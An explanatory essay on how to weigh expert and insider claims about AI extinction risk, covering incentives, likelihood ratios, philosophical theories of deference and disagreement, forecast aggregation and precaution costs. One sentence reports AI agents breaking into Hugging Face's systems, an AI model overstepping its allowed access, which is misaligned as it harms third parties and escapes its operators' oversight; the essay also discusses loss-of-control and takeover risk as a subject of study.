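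Serazio, a professor of communication, wrote that the risks can be real and that the warnings may be part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". The Jacobin article doesn't dispute that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Both mainly describe what the warnings do for the companies, and the people giving those warnings could still be completely sincere.

It is also unclear whether the warnings help the companies. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* pointed out that politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses, which could cost the companies revenue and spoil their share sales. The article also noted that speaking out can benefit individuals, who may get podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

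According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon gave up the shares Anthropic had promised him by leaving after four months, because staff must stay six months before they own any. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of recklessness in front of a very large audience.

The best evidence of sincerity may be what people said when they were not addressing the public. In an internal Anthropic chat, one employee wrote of Coxon's posts "It's what we've all been saying", and added that it was now just "public-facing". The New York Times saw the messages, and The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* carried its report. An employee has little reason to market AI to colleagues who are already building it. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI,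 and it chose which messages to quote, so they don't show how many colleagues disagreed.)

Sceptics often ask why people who believe AI is this dangerous don't all resign. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk, and that the companies would carry on without him. Someone could give these reasons sincerely or as an excuse to keep a good salary. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reported that Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to distrust what she said because the company pays her.

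### How much a statement reveals about belief

A warning is strong evidence that the speaker believes it only if people who don't believe it would rarely give it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability that someone would make a statement if they believed it, divided by the probability if they didn't. Multiplying the prior odds that the speaker believes the statement by this ratio gives the updated odds.

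Suppose you think an AI company employee who owns shares is equally likely to believe or not believe that AI could cause human extinction. The employee then posts a warning. If 40% of such employees who believe this would post one, and 20% of those who don't would too, believers are 40 ÷ 20 = 2 times as likely to post a warning. The odds that the employee believes it therefore rise from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

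Now suppose a researcher resigns just before receiving any shares and gives the same warning. Perhaps 5% of believers would go that far, but only 0.1% of non-believers would. The ratio is 50, and the probability that the researcher believes the warning rises to 98%. Resigning is stronger evidence than posting a warning, even though far fewer believers would do it, because hardly any non-believers would.

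The same calculation works for reassurance. All the numbers in the table are invented, and each row starts from a probability of 50%.

| Who says what | Would say it if they believed it | Would say it if they didn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that they believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with shares warns of extinction | 40% | 20% | 2 | 67% |
| Researcher resigns before receiving shares and warns of extinction | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 98% |
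| Head of a chip company says the risk is negligible | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Safety researcher with a grant to study extinction warns of it | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| The same safety researcher says the risk is negligible | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |

Coxon's resignation most resembles the second row, though the ratio should probably be below 50, since he kept his OpenAI shares and could expect some reward from fame. Hubinger's post is harder to place. He kept his job and praised his employer's efforts, but few companies would want a senior employee to announce that the company has no plan for its product's main danger. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that a risk warning Anthropic planned to give investors would mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is almost no evidence of what Anthropic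 believes, with a ratio close to 1, because companies list even remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

A personal sacrifice is evidence only for the belief that motivated it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned in protest. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk and left because OpenAI was careless about more ordinary dangers. Newspapers could still easily add him to a list of insiders who fear extinction.

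### Reassurance from people with a stake

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that Hinton's predictions are all wrong and that his figure has no basis in science or research. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so Huang had a reason to say this whatever he believed. His argument may still be good, and Hinton came close to accepting it. According to DoNews, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that the danger was real and serious.

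The same discount applies to an investor with money in AI companies who says there is nothing to fear. But critics should decide which way the incentive runs. If talk of extinction makes AI easier to sell, investors and executives who dismiss it are speaking against their interests. Employees who warn of extinction are speaking against theirs if such talk drives away customers and brings regulation. A critic who uses the first theory to dismiss Hubinger and the second to dismiss Huang could dismiss anyone with a stake, whatever they said.

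Officials have stakes too. Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". Armed forces want the most capable systems and don't want to fall behind a rival, so an official who privately shared Coxon's fears might well have said the same.

Academics outside the industry may have a reputation to protect, even if they don't have shares. Gary Marcus has argued for years that current AI is less capable than its makers think, and conceding that the insiders are right would hurt his reputation. His advice in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) not to worry about extinction by 2030 could therefore be expected. It is more informative that he also defended Coxon, an opponent in this argument, against false claims that Coxon had been a junior employee or a political operative.

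Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is another academic whom a journalist might quote as calm about extinction from AI. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But he also wants companies to stop developing agents that have hacking tools and run for days without supervision, and suggests that Congress might step in.

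Safety researchers depend on concern about AI much as Huang depends on confidence in it. Some receive grants from organisations that treat AI as a threat to humanity, including Open Philanthropy, which also helped fund ESPAI. Money is only part of the connection. In a discussion of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a commenter argued that the 17 experts interviewed were close to Open Philanthropy in outlook and culture, whether or not they had received its money. Others in the same position might share an office with the funder's staff or be friends with them.

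Most safety researchers probably chose the field because they were already worried, so their stake in it doesn't make them insincere. But someone who stops worrying may leave, and a funder is unlikely to support a newcomer who was never worried. We would therefore expect people in these jobs to be worried whether the danger is large or small.

### Why sincerity is not accuracy

Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, but may have been sincere. Marcus was presumably also sincere and wrong when he called Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy".

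Suppose you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a resignation has convinced you beyond doubt that an insider is alarmed. You then need a second likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the insider would be alarmed if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability if none is. Suppose 80% of people in that position would be alarmed in the first case and 40% in the second, because AI companies attract people who take the idea seriously and surround them with others who do. The ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9 and your probability rises to 18%. Only better evidence about the 80% and 40% figures could raise it further, since you are already certain that the insider is sincere.

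Marks's remark about senior staff shows how hard those two numbers are to estimate. Senior people may be more worried because they know more. But the Los Angeles Times noted that disagreement over AI's dangers was one reason Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so the company's most senior people were worried before they founded it.

Marcus suggests separating what Coxon is in a position to know from what he isn't. After three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon can testify to what many of his colleagues think and how the companies behave. He posted that neither company was acting responsibly, but his account to Axios was milder. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. His claim about extinction goes beyond anything he could have observed at work.

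### What an open letter shows

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

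The statement refutes the claim that no serious expert is concerned about extinction. One well-qualified signatory would have been enough, provided the signature was sincere, and there were many. But the statement can't show what share of experts are concerned, because the list of signatories doesn't show how many people read it and disagreed. If 400 AI researchers sign a letter that only 500 have seen, 80% of those who saw it signed. The published list would be the same if 20,000 had seen it, about as many as ESPAI invited in 2024, but the share would be 2%.

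A short statement also attracts people with different opinions. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign the 2023 statement, which didn't ask anyone to slow down. A letter two months earlier had called for an immediate pause in building more powerful systems, and Elon Musk, who signed it, launched an AI company the same year.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the open letter of July 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The letter asked for an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", though some news reports described it as a call for a global slowdown. An employee could want such tools to exist without wanting anyone to use them yet. Clark listed the chief executive of Anthropic and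 co-founders of several AI companies among the signatories. Their support made signing safer for everyone below them, which probably brought in more names and made each one weaker evidence of strong feeling.

Media lists of expert opinions have the same limits. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts, and anyone could collect nine reassurances. But a few dissenters can disprove a claim that everyone agrees. Coxon wrote about what "the people building AI" believe, as if they all agreed. The Albanian-language site Mesazhi reports in *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të* that the BBC then found sceptics who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, some of whom replied "Lol". One former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought the fear was exaggerated because the warnings lacked detail and evidence.

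### What silence shows

Most AI company employees have said nothing in public about extinction. Their silence is stronger evidence that they aren't worried if worried employees would usually speak up. Suppose half of a company's staff are worried and the unworried half never comment. If 90% of the worried employees would say so publicly, someone who stays silent has a 9% chance of being worried. If 30% would, the chance is 41%, not far below the 50% for staff as a whole.

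Many worried people appear to stay quiet. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's risks. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and express fear in private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes a report based on interviews with more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Mowshowitz called the wave of statements after Coxon's resignation a "preference cascade", in which people reveal an opinion they already held once they see others do so. If that is right, employees' silence before September was poor evidence that they weren't worried.

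Their silence was not evidence that they were alarmed either. People who think extinction is a fantasy have little reason to say so publicly, and those who spoke to the BBC did so after a journalist asked. Wright also reported that some researchers in the companies' private debates believe humans will always be able to outsmart and control AI. We would learn more from an anonymous survey of a company's entire staff than from counting who has spoken out, as long as most of them answered.

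## How far to defer to experts who disagree

Well-informed people disagree about AI risk, even after a reader allows for old answers, gaps in experts' knowledge and what the experts stand to gain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's long discussion of AI risk, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Philosophers have several theories about what to believe when experts disagree, and they usually illustrate them with doctors, weather forecasters and mathematicians. AI is a harder case because the evidence can change within months, and nobody will learn whether AI causes an existential catastrophe in time to use the answer.

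### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, their track records, and agreement from other experts.

Novices find experts' arguments hard to judge because they rest mostly on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only people in the field can check. But if a novice sees one expert rebut every point and the other never manage to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. On AI risk, both sides have had years to prepare replies, so this evidence rarely favours either. Rebuttals are more useful for judging single claims. For example, anyone can see that Geoffrey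 Hinton conceded something to Jensen Huang when he denied that his own figure was a prediction.

Surveys measure how much experts agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they copied one another. Credentials also reflect agreement among experts, since established members of a field award them to people who have mastered what those members consider fundamental. Hinton's Nobel Prize is therefore good evidence that he understands the methods behind modern AI, but not that he is good at predicting catastrophes.

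An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared across a whole field is harder to spot, and consulting more experts from that field doesn't help.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can use them because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Novices can eventually check forecasts of AI benchmark scores in the same way, but not forecasts of extinction.

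Goldman also suggests that experts with proven records can vouch for others. A reader could find the people who predicted AI progress best and adopt their view of the danger. However, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones, so this method would not have favoured either alarm or calm.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether judging experts' reliability will dependably lead laypeople to better beliefs. This doubt is partly justified for AI risk. Goldman's tests can rule out a commentator with a poor record and a large shareholding, but the 25% group and the 0.1% group would both pass them.

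### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

A reader who has found a trustworthy expert must still decide what to do with their own reasons. Linda Zagzebski gave the most deferential answer in 2012. She argued that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than simply joining them, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*. On her view, if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski compares this deference to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. You still know that you are in a hurry, but you don't weigh the hurry against the law.

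The main argument for this view comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. On average, you will disagree on 34 of every 100 questions, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. If you always follow the expert, you will be right 90% of the time. If you let your own reasons overrule the expert in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, you will be right only 85% of the time.

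Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that a better rule is to follow the expert except when the expert's claim is highly doubtful. You can only notice that a claim is doubtful by comparing it with other things you know, so you can't have set that knowledge aside. Zagzebski accepts that you needn't obey a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, because you trust the doctor less than you trust your own belief that this is too many. Lackey regards this comparison as weighing evidence, though Zagzebski doesn't call it that.

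Lackey also objects that Zagzebski's view offers no good answer when two authorities disagree, because their statements can't both replace your reasons and you have no reasons left for choosing between them. Such disagreement is normal among experts on AI risk. Lackey would instead treat every expert as an advisor, whose testimony is one piece of evidence among others. Jurors do this when they hear experts for the prosecution and the defence.

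*Preemptive Authority* defends Zagzebski's side, arguing that laypeople can reject some outrageous expert judgements without giving up the idea of replacement, but should not reject them all, because some outrageous judgements are true. In AI, for example, most of LEAP's experts in 2025 would have found a forecast of 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026 outrageous, and a reader who dismissed every forecast that sounded absurd would have dismissed the correct one.

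Even so, Lackey's view suits a fast-moving field better. Lackey points out that once an authority's judgment has replaced a person's own reasons, that person can't use those reasons to assess later evidence. Someone who let the median answer from the December 2024 ESPAI survey replace their own reasons would have had no way to notice that anything relevant had happened since.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes a form of deference that avoids this. Suppose you trust a weather forecaster's judgement completely, and she gives a 5% chance of rain, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would say if she knew about the seeding, rather than 5%. More generally, if her probabilities are P′ and your extra information is X, your probability for an event H should be P′(H | X), her probability for H given X. Elga calls someone you treat this way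 a guru. An AI researcher who answered a survey in 2024 is like the forecaster, and X is everything that has happened in AI since then.

Elga adds that such complete deference is rarely right. If the forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, for example, you would conclude that she had gone mad. The method also requires you to guess how someone else would respond to new evidence, and worried readers may guess differently from calm ones.

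Lackey's approach also has a weakness. She says that when we can't tell which expert is more reliable, we can still tell who explains things more clearly and takes our concerns more seriously. Those are good reasons to learn from someone, but an expert on AI risk can do both and still give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### When equally good judges disagree

Elga mainly discusses cases where you disagree with someone who has the same evidence as you and whom you consider equally likely to be right. Suppose you and a friend watch a close horse race, and you think Horse A won but your friend thinks Horse B did. Elga argues that you should give the two judgements equal weight, even if yours is correct.

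Otherwise, you could gain confidence in yourself far too easily. If you were 70% confident of being right after each disagreement, then after a hundred disagreements you would think you had been right in about 70 of them and were clearly the better judge, without having checked the result of a single race.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving a peer's opinion equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. If you are confident of a claim and your equal is just as confident that it is false, equal weight requires you both to move to 50% confidence, however strongly the evidence supports one side. Kelly thinks a rational belief depends on all the evidence, both the facts and what other people make of them. A colleague's opinion is evidence just as the colour of litmus paper is, and there is no reason to count one and ignore the other.

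Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to colleagues separately. They all say, wrongly, that it contains an error. The mathematician should still become less confident. One colleague's doubt should lower that confidence only a little, because a proof is very strong evidence, but the independent doubts of the whole profession can outweigh it. Kelly thinks the evidence can also outweigh other people's opinions. If you calculate your share of a restaurant bill as $43 and a friend says $450, more than the entire bill, you can ignore your friend. Elga agrees, but for a different reason. His reason is that before doing the sum, you would have expected any answer that struck you as insane to be the mistaken one.

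Philosophers have not settled whether equals who disagree should move towards each other's views. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) defends the view that they should, but reports that critics have attacked it so severely that someone has already written its obituary.

For a non-expert, the two theories often have much the same implications. Someone who can't assess an argument about how training shapes an AI system's aims has little evidence except opinions, so on Kelly's view, too, they should rely mainly on those. The theories differ more when the reader can examine the evidence. For example, a reader who has watched an AI system write a working program still has that evidence about its abilities, whatever a survey finds.

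Applying either theory takes care when the evidence changes quickly. Elga says that your confidence should depend on the circumstances of the disagreement. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day is hot, you may reasonably be 80% sure that your friend made the mistake. For AI, an important circumstance is how recently each person has examined the evidence. Two equally talented researchers are not equally qualified to judge what AI can do if one last tested a system in 2024 and the other has tested one since. On Kelly's view, two researchers who compromised on an estimate of 10% in January have no reason to keep it in November if the facts they were judging have changed.

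Elga argues that equal weight doesn't require everyone to suspend judgement on every controversial subject. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't consider Beth as likely as herself to be right about abortion and doesn't have to give Beth's view equal weight.

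The concerned and sceptical forecasters resemble Ann and Beth. The two groups disagreed about how fast societies change and how far to trust long theoretical arguments, so each had grounds for thinking the other unreliable. By Elga's standard, they could discuss AI for many hours, hardly change their minds and still be rational. But an outsider with no settled view on those wider questions has no such grounds for discounting either group, and could get them only by adopting one group's opinion of the other.

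### When agreement is evidence

Two experts who agree are not always better evidence than one. Goldman gives the example of a guru (in the ordinary sense, not Elga's) whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing more from the followers', even though they are exactly as reliable as the guru.

Suppose an expert would accept a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If you start out 50% confident in the claim, learning that the expert accepts it raises your confidence to 80%. The table shows how your confidence changes when a second expert agrees.

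| How the second expert reached the opinion | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Your new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the first 40% of the time and otherwise has no opinion | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Tests the first expert's reasons before agreeing | 90% | 45% | 89% |
| Investigates separately | 80% | 20% | 94% |

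A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Agreement between experts who are in contact therefore still adds evidence if they check each other's reasoning.

Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Each group had presumably learned its view from persuasive teachers, so counting the philosophers on each side would mostly measure how many students each university had taught. AI safety researchers who entered the field after reading the same few authors may be in a similar position, and so may machine learning researchers whose supervisors laughed at the subject.

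The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed in 2013 that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Researchers can also agree because they share a bias or a common enemy. Miller gave three conditions that together make such explanations unlikely:

- The people who agree use the same standards of evidence, formal methods and basic concepts, so they really are agreeing about the same thing.
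- Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion.
- The people who agree come from varied social backgrounds, which makes it less likely that they share a bias.

The claim that AI's abilities have grown quickly since 2022 meets these conditions fairly well. Benchmark scores, companies' revenue and solutions to open mathematical problems all support it, and both critics and supporters of the industry accept much of this evidence. The claim that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction meets them poorly, because researchers disagree about it and don't share a standard for deciding how much a theoretical argument proves. The leaders at the Summit on Existential Security came closer to agreement, since none of them put the risk of extinction or disempowerment below 5%, but they were not a varied group.

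A survey alone can't establish a consensus in Miller's sense, because it counts opinions without showing what produced them. Hawks's *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* discusses an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor of the journal Science, who complains that the public mistakes scientific consensus for the result of an opinion poll. If consensus were just a poll result, anyone could discredit it by finding a few scientists who disagree. Thorp describes it as a process involving evidence, which a few dissenters don't undo.

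### How many independent opinions a survey contains

Experts' opinions usually fall somewhere between copied and independent. If their errors are equally correlated, a simple formula gives the number of independent experts whose average would be as accurate as theirs:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula comes from the variance of the experts' average, which measures how far that average typically falls from the truth. If each expert's error has variance V, the average of n independent experts has variance V/n. When the errors are correlated, the variance is V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Dividing V by this second variance gives the effective number of experts.

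For 1,000 experts whose errors correlate at 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10.

| Experts | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

However many experts take part, their opinions can't be worth more than 1/r independent opinions, where r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 experts to 1,000 adds less than one independent opinion. Ten people who are individually as accurate, but whose errors are uncorrelated with one another's and with the experts', would be worth as much as the thousand experts. This is a reason to want estimates from historians, security specialists and superforecasters as well as from a larger sample of AI researchers.

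Nobody knows r, the correlation between experts' errors, for estimates of extinction, because nobody knows the errors. Experts' benchmark forecasts give a hint that it isn't close to zero, since most of them missed in the same direction. Agreement doesn't reveal r, because accurate experts also agree. Nor does disagreement show that errors are independent, since estimates can range from 0.1% to 60% and still be too high or too low as a whole if all the experts overlooked the same thing.

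### What the average expert thinks

If Ruth puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.16% and Omar puts it at 20%, Elga's rule seems to require them to split the difference, but the result depends on how they average. The ordinary average is about 10%. On a scale where going from 0.1% to 1% is as large a step as going from 1% to about 10%, the midpoint is about 2%.

The same choice arises with larger groups. Suppose five experts give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

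| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.4% |

For the last method, you turn each probability into odds (20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability. The combined odds are about 0.046, or a probability of 4.4%.

The mean is the right choice if you think one of the five experts has the correct model of the world and each is equally likely to have it. The expert at 60% then has a one-in-five chance of being right, which alone adds 12 percentage points to the mean. The mean also reflects a minority's warning even when a confident majority disagrees. But the lowest answers hardly affect it. If the expert at 0.1% changed to one in a billion, the mean would still be 17.2%.

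The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answer is, which helps if the expert at 60% is a crank but hurts if that expert has seen something the others haven't.

The geometric mean of the odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If a discovery tripled all five experts' odds, it would also give the same answer, 12%, whether you updated their estimates before or after combining them. The mean would give 28% if you updated first and 38% if you combined first, which is awkward in a field where the evidence changes every few months. The median doesn't depend on the order either, at least with an odd number of experts. The drawback of the geometric mean is that one extremely low answer can dominate. If the lowest expert changed to one in a billion, the combined estimate would fall from 4.4% to 0.3%, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero.

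All three methods can be too cautious if the experts have different evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Two experts then each make a separate discovery that triples the odds, so both say 25%. Any average of their answers is 25%. But someone who knew about both discoveries would triple the odds twice, reaching 9 to 9, and say 50%. Averaging suits people who have judged the same evidence differently. That is closer to the situation on AI risk, where most of the arguments are public. The exception is people inside AI companies who have seen different unpublished results.

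### Trusting your own analysis

Some readers will have studied the arguments and formed their own view. In 2017 two essayists gave opposing advice about how much weight to give such a view. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, by Gregory Lewis, a doctor, argues that you should treat your own opinion as one among many and give it no more weight than you would give an equally reliable stranger's. On most questions, that means believing roughly what the relevant experts believe.

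Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, argued against habitual deference to experts in the book *Inadequate Equilibria*. The book argues that institutions can keep making obvious mistakes when nobody able to correct them would gain by doing so. One example was the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky had accepted the view of some economists that the bank was creating too little money, which someone who always deferred to central bankers would have rejected. By Yudkowsky's account, Japan's economy improved after the bank changed course.

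Yudkowsky also argued that the cranks who most need modesty won't practice it, while careful people may defer even when they are right. A defender of modesty can answer that success stories are poor evidence unless someone also counts the times confident outsiders were wrong, since nearly everyone who rejects expert opinion believes they have found an exception.

Elga's argument about numbers supports Lewis. If 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you are independently get a different answer, you should abandon yours. But if everyone deferred, nobody would produce the independent answers that make agreement informative. Suppose a researcher whose own estimate is 2% tells a survey 10% because that was the last published median. The survey then counts an old opinion twice, and respondents' errors become more correlated. Lewis's essay largely solves this problem by separating your own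 impression of a question from what you believe after taking other people's views into account. Experts should give surveys their own impression and act on the adjusted belief.

How far to defer to experts should also depend on the claim. Readers who forecast AI benchmark scores in 2025 can now check whether they did better than the median expert, and some did. A reader whose private analysis puts the risk of extinction at 90%, or at one in a million, has no such record to justify keeping that estimate when everyone else disagrees.

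### An assessment that records disagreement

The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It makes no specific policy recommendations and doesn't combine experts' opinions into one number. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

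Unlike an average, a written assessment can describe how far experts disagree and why. An official can then see whether they disagree about what current systems do, which tests might soon settle, or about how societies respond to danger, which tests probably won't settle soon.

It also leaves more work to the reader. A description of two camps doesn't show how many people are in each or which has the better record, and a small group of dissenters can look like half the field. A few editors also judge which disagreements to include. The report came out in February 2026, too early to take account of METR's findings at Anthropic in November 2026. Its organisers had already published shorter updates in autumn 2025 because a yearly report was too slow for the field.

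### Deciding without agreeing

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on what to do about it. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability of the catastrophe × share of the risk the precaution removes × loss > cost

Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The table applies the formula to three precautions with invented costs and effects, using the sceptical and concerned forecasters' estimates.

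| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above | Sceptics (0.1%) | Concerned (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of serious incidents | $500 million | 10% | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Government tests before every major release | $50 billion | 10% | 5% | No | Yes |
| A long ban on more capable systems | $2 trillion | 50% | 40% | No | No |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 250, but they disagree about only one of the three policies. For incident reporting, they need only agree that the risk is above 0.05%.

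The obvious objection is that this reasoning can justify precautions against almost anything. If the loss is human extinction, $10 trillion is far too low. At $10 quadrillion, the ban would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.04%, and even the sceptics would have to support it. With a large enough loss, the formula would also justify spending billions in case a new telescope attracts hostile aliens, because few people could prove that the probability is zero.

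Part of the answer is that the formula needs evidence that the precaution would work, as well as a probability that nobody has refuted. No one has evidence that leaving the telescope unbuilt would make humanity safer, and it might equally prevent astronomers from spotting a dangerous asteroid in time. When two opposite invented dangers are equally plausible, they cancel out, however large the losses. AI risk is different because many people who build and test the systems take it seriously, and because some precautions address failures that have already happened. OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems only because Hugging Face told it, which is evidence that a duty to report incidents would reveal some failures.

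The same requirement counts against using the formula to support drastic measures. A ban might halve the risk, or it might increase it by handing the lead to less careful developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI is likely to make existential risk worse. If a precaution might increase the risk, placing a higher value on the loss raises both the benefit of success and the harm of a mistake. Agreement that the danger is not negligible is therefore enough to justify cheap, reversible measures, but the case for a ban also needs good evidence about its effects.

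## Three reported claims checked step by step

The three claims below, two warnings and a reassurance, appeared in the media between November 2025 and November 2026. Each has a table with the seven questions in the same order, and the text discusses only the most important answers. Each check ends with an indented sentence, which is the strongest version of the claim that the evidence supports.

### A 10% chance that AI "kills us all"

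In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, that the median view among the researchers in AI Impacts' survey was roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The institute is a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.

| Question | Answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
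| Who answered? | Authors at six leading AI venues; one in ten of those invited replied | Fair for "researchers surveyed", but not for "AI researchers" in general |
| What was the question? | The chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% is not the chance that everyone dies |
| How have their forecasts fared? | Too slow on AI's abilities, untested on catastrophe | Little |
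| How old is the opinion? | 23 months | "Was", not "is" |
| Does their knowledge cover the risk? | They know AI better than they know how society would respond to it | The 10% is a judgement and not a measurement |
| What do they stand to gain or lose? | Little, since AI Impacts publishes no names; Scher's employer campaigns on this danger | Little, because anyone can look up the survey |
| How far should it move the reader? | Far enough to drop the idea that only campaigners worry | Supports taking the danger seriously, but no exact figure |

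Scher named the survey and gave its median correctly. But "kills us all" covers only extinction, and the survey's question also included disempowerment. If the researchers answered consistently, their median for extinction alone is at most 10%, and nobody knows how much lower it is.

The words "if we keep building it" add a condition that was not in ESPAI's question, but this changes the estimate only slightly. Suppose a researcher puts the overall risk at 10%, sees a 90% chance that people will keep building more advanced AI, and thinks there is no risk if they stop. The risk if people keep building is then 10% ÷ 0.9, or about 11%.

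Journalists had already shortened the question in the same way. Scientific American noted that the headlines about ESPAI's 2023 round were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* began with a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That wording left out disempowerment and added loss of control, which came from the version of the question whose median answer was 10%.

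Scher's use of the present tense is a smaller problem. The researchers answered in December 2024, and the events of 2026 may have made them more worried. But the median was 5% in 2022, 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so there is no steady trend from which to estimate a current figure.

The TVW report also quoted Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, who thinks talk of an AI takeover is overblown and the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will filter the information people receive. Respondents to ESPAI, the survey Scher cited, also gave LeCun's worry plenty of support. Portfolio reported that 77% of them thought the large-scale manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and around 70% said the same of authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. The figure for AI causing a catastrophe was 43%.

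> In December 2024, the median answer among AI researchers who replied to a large survey was a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

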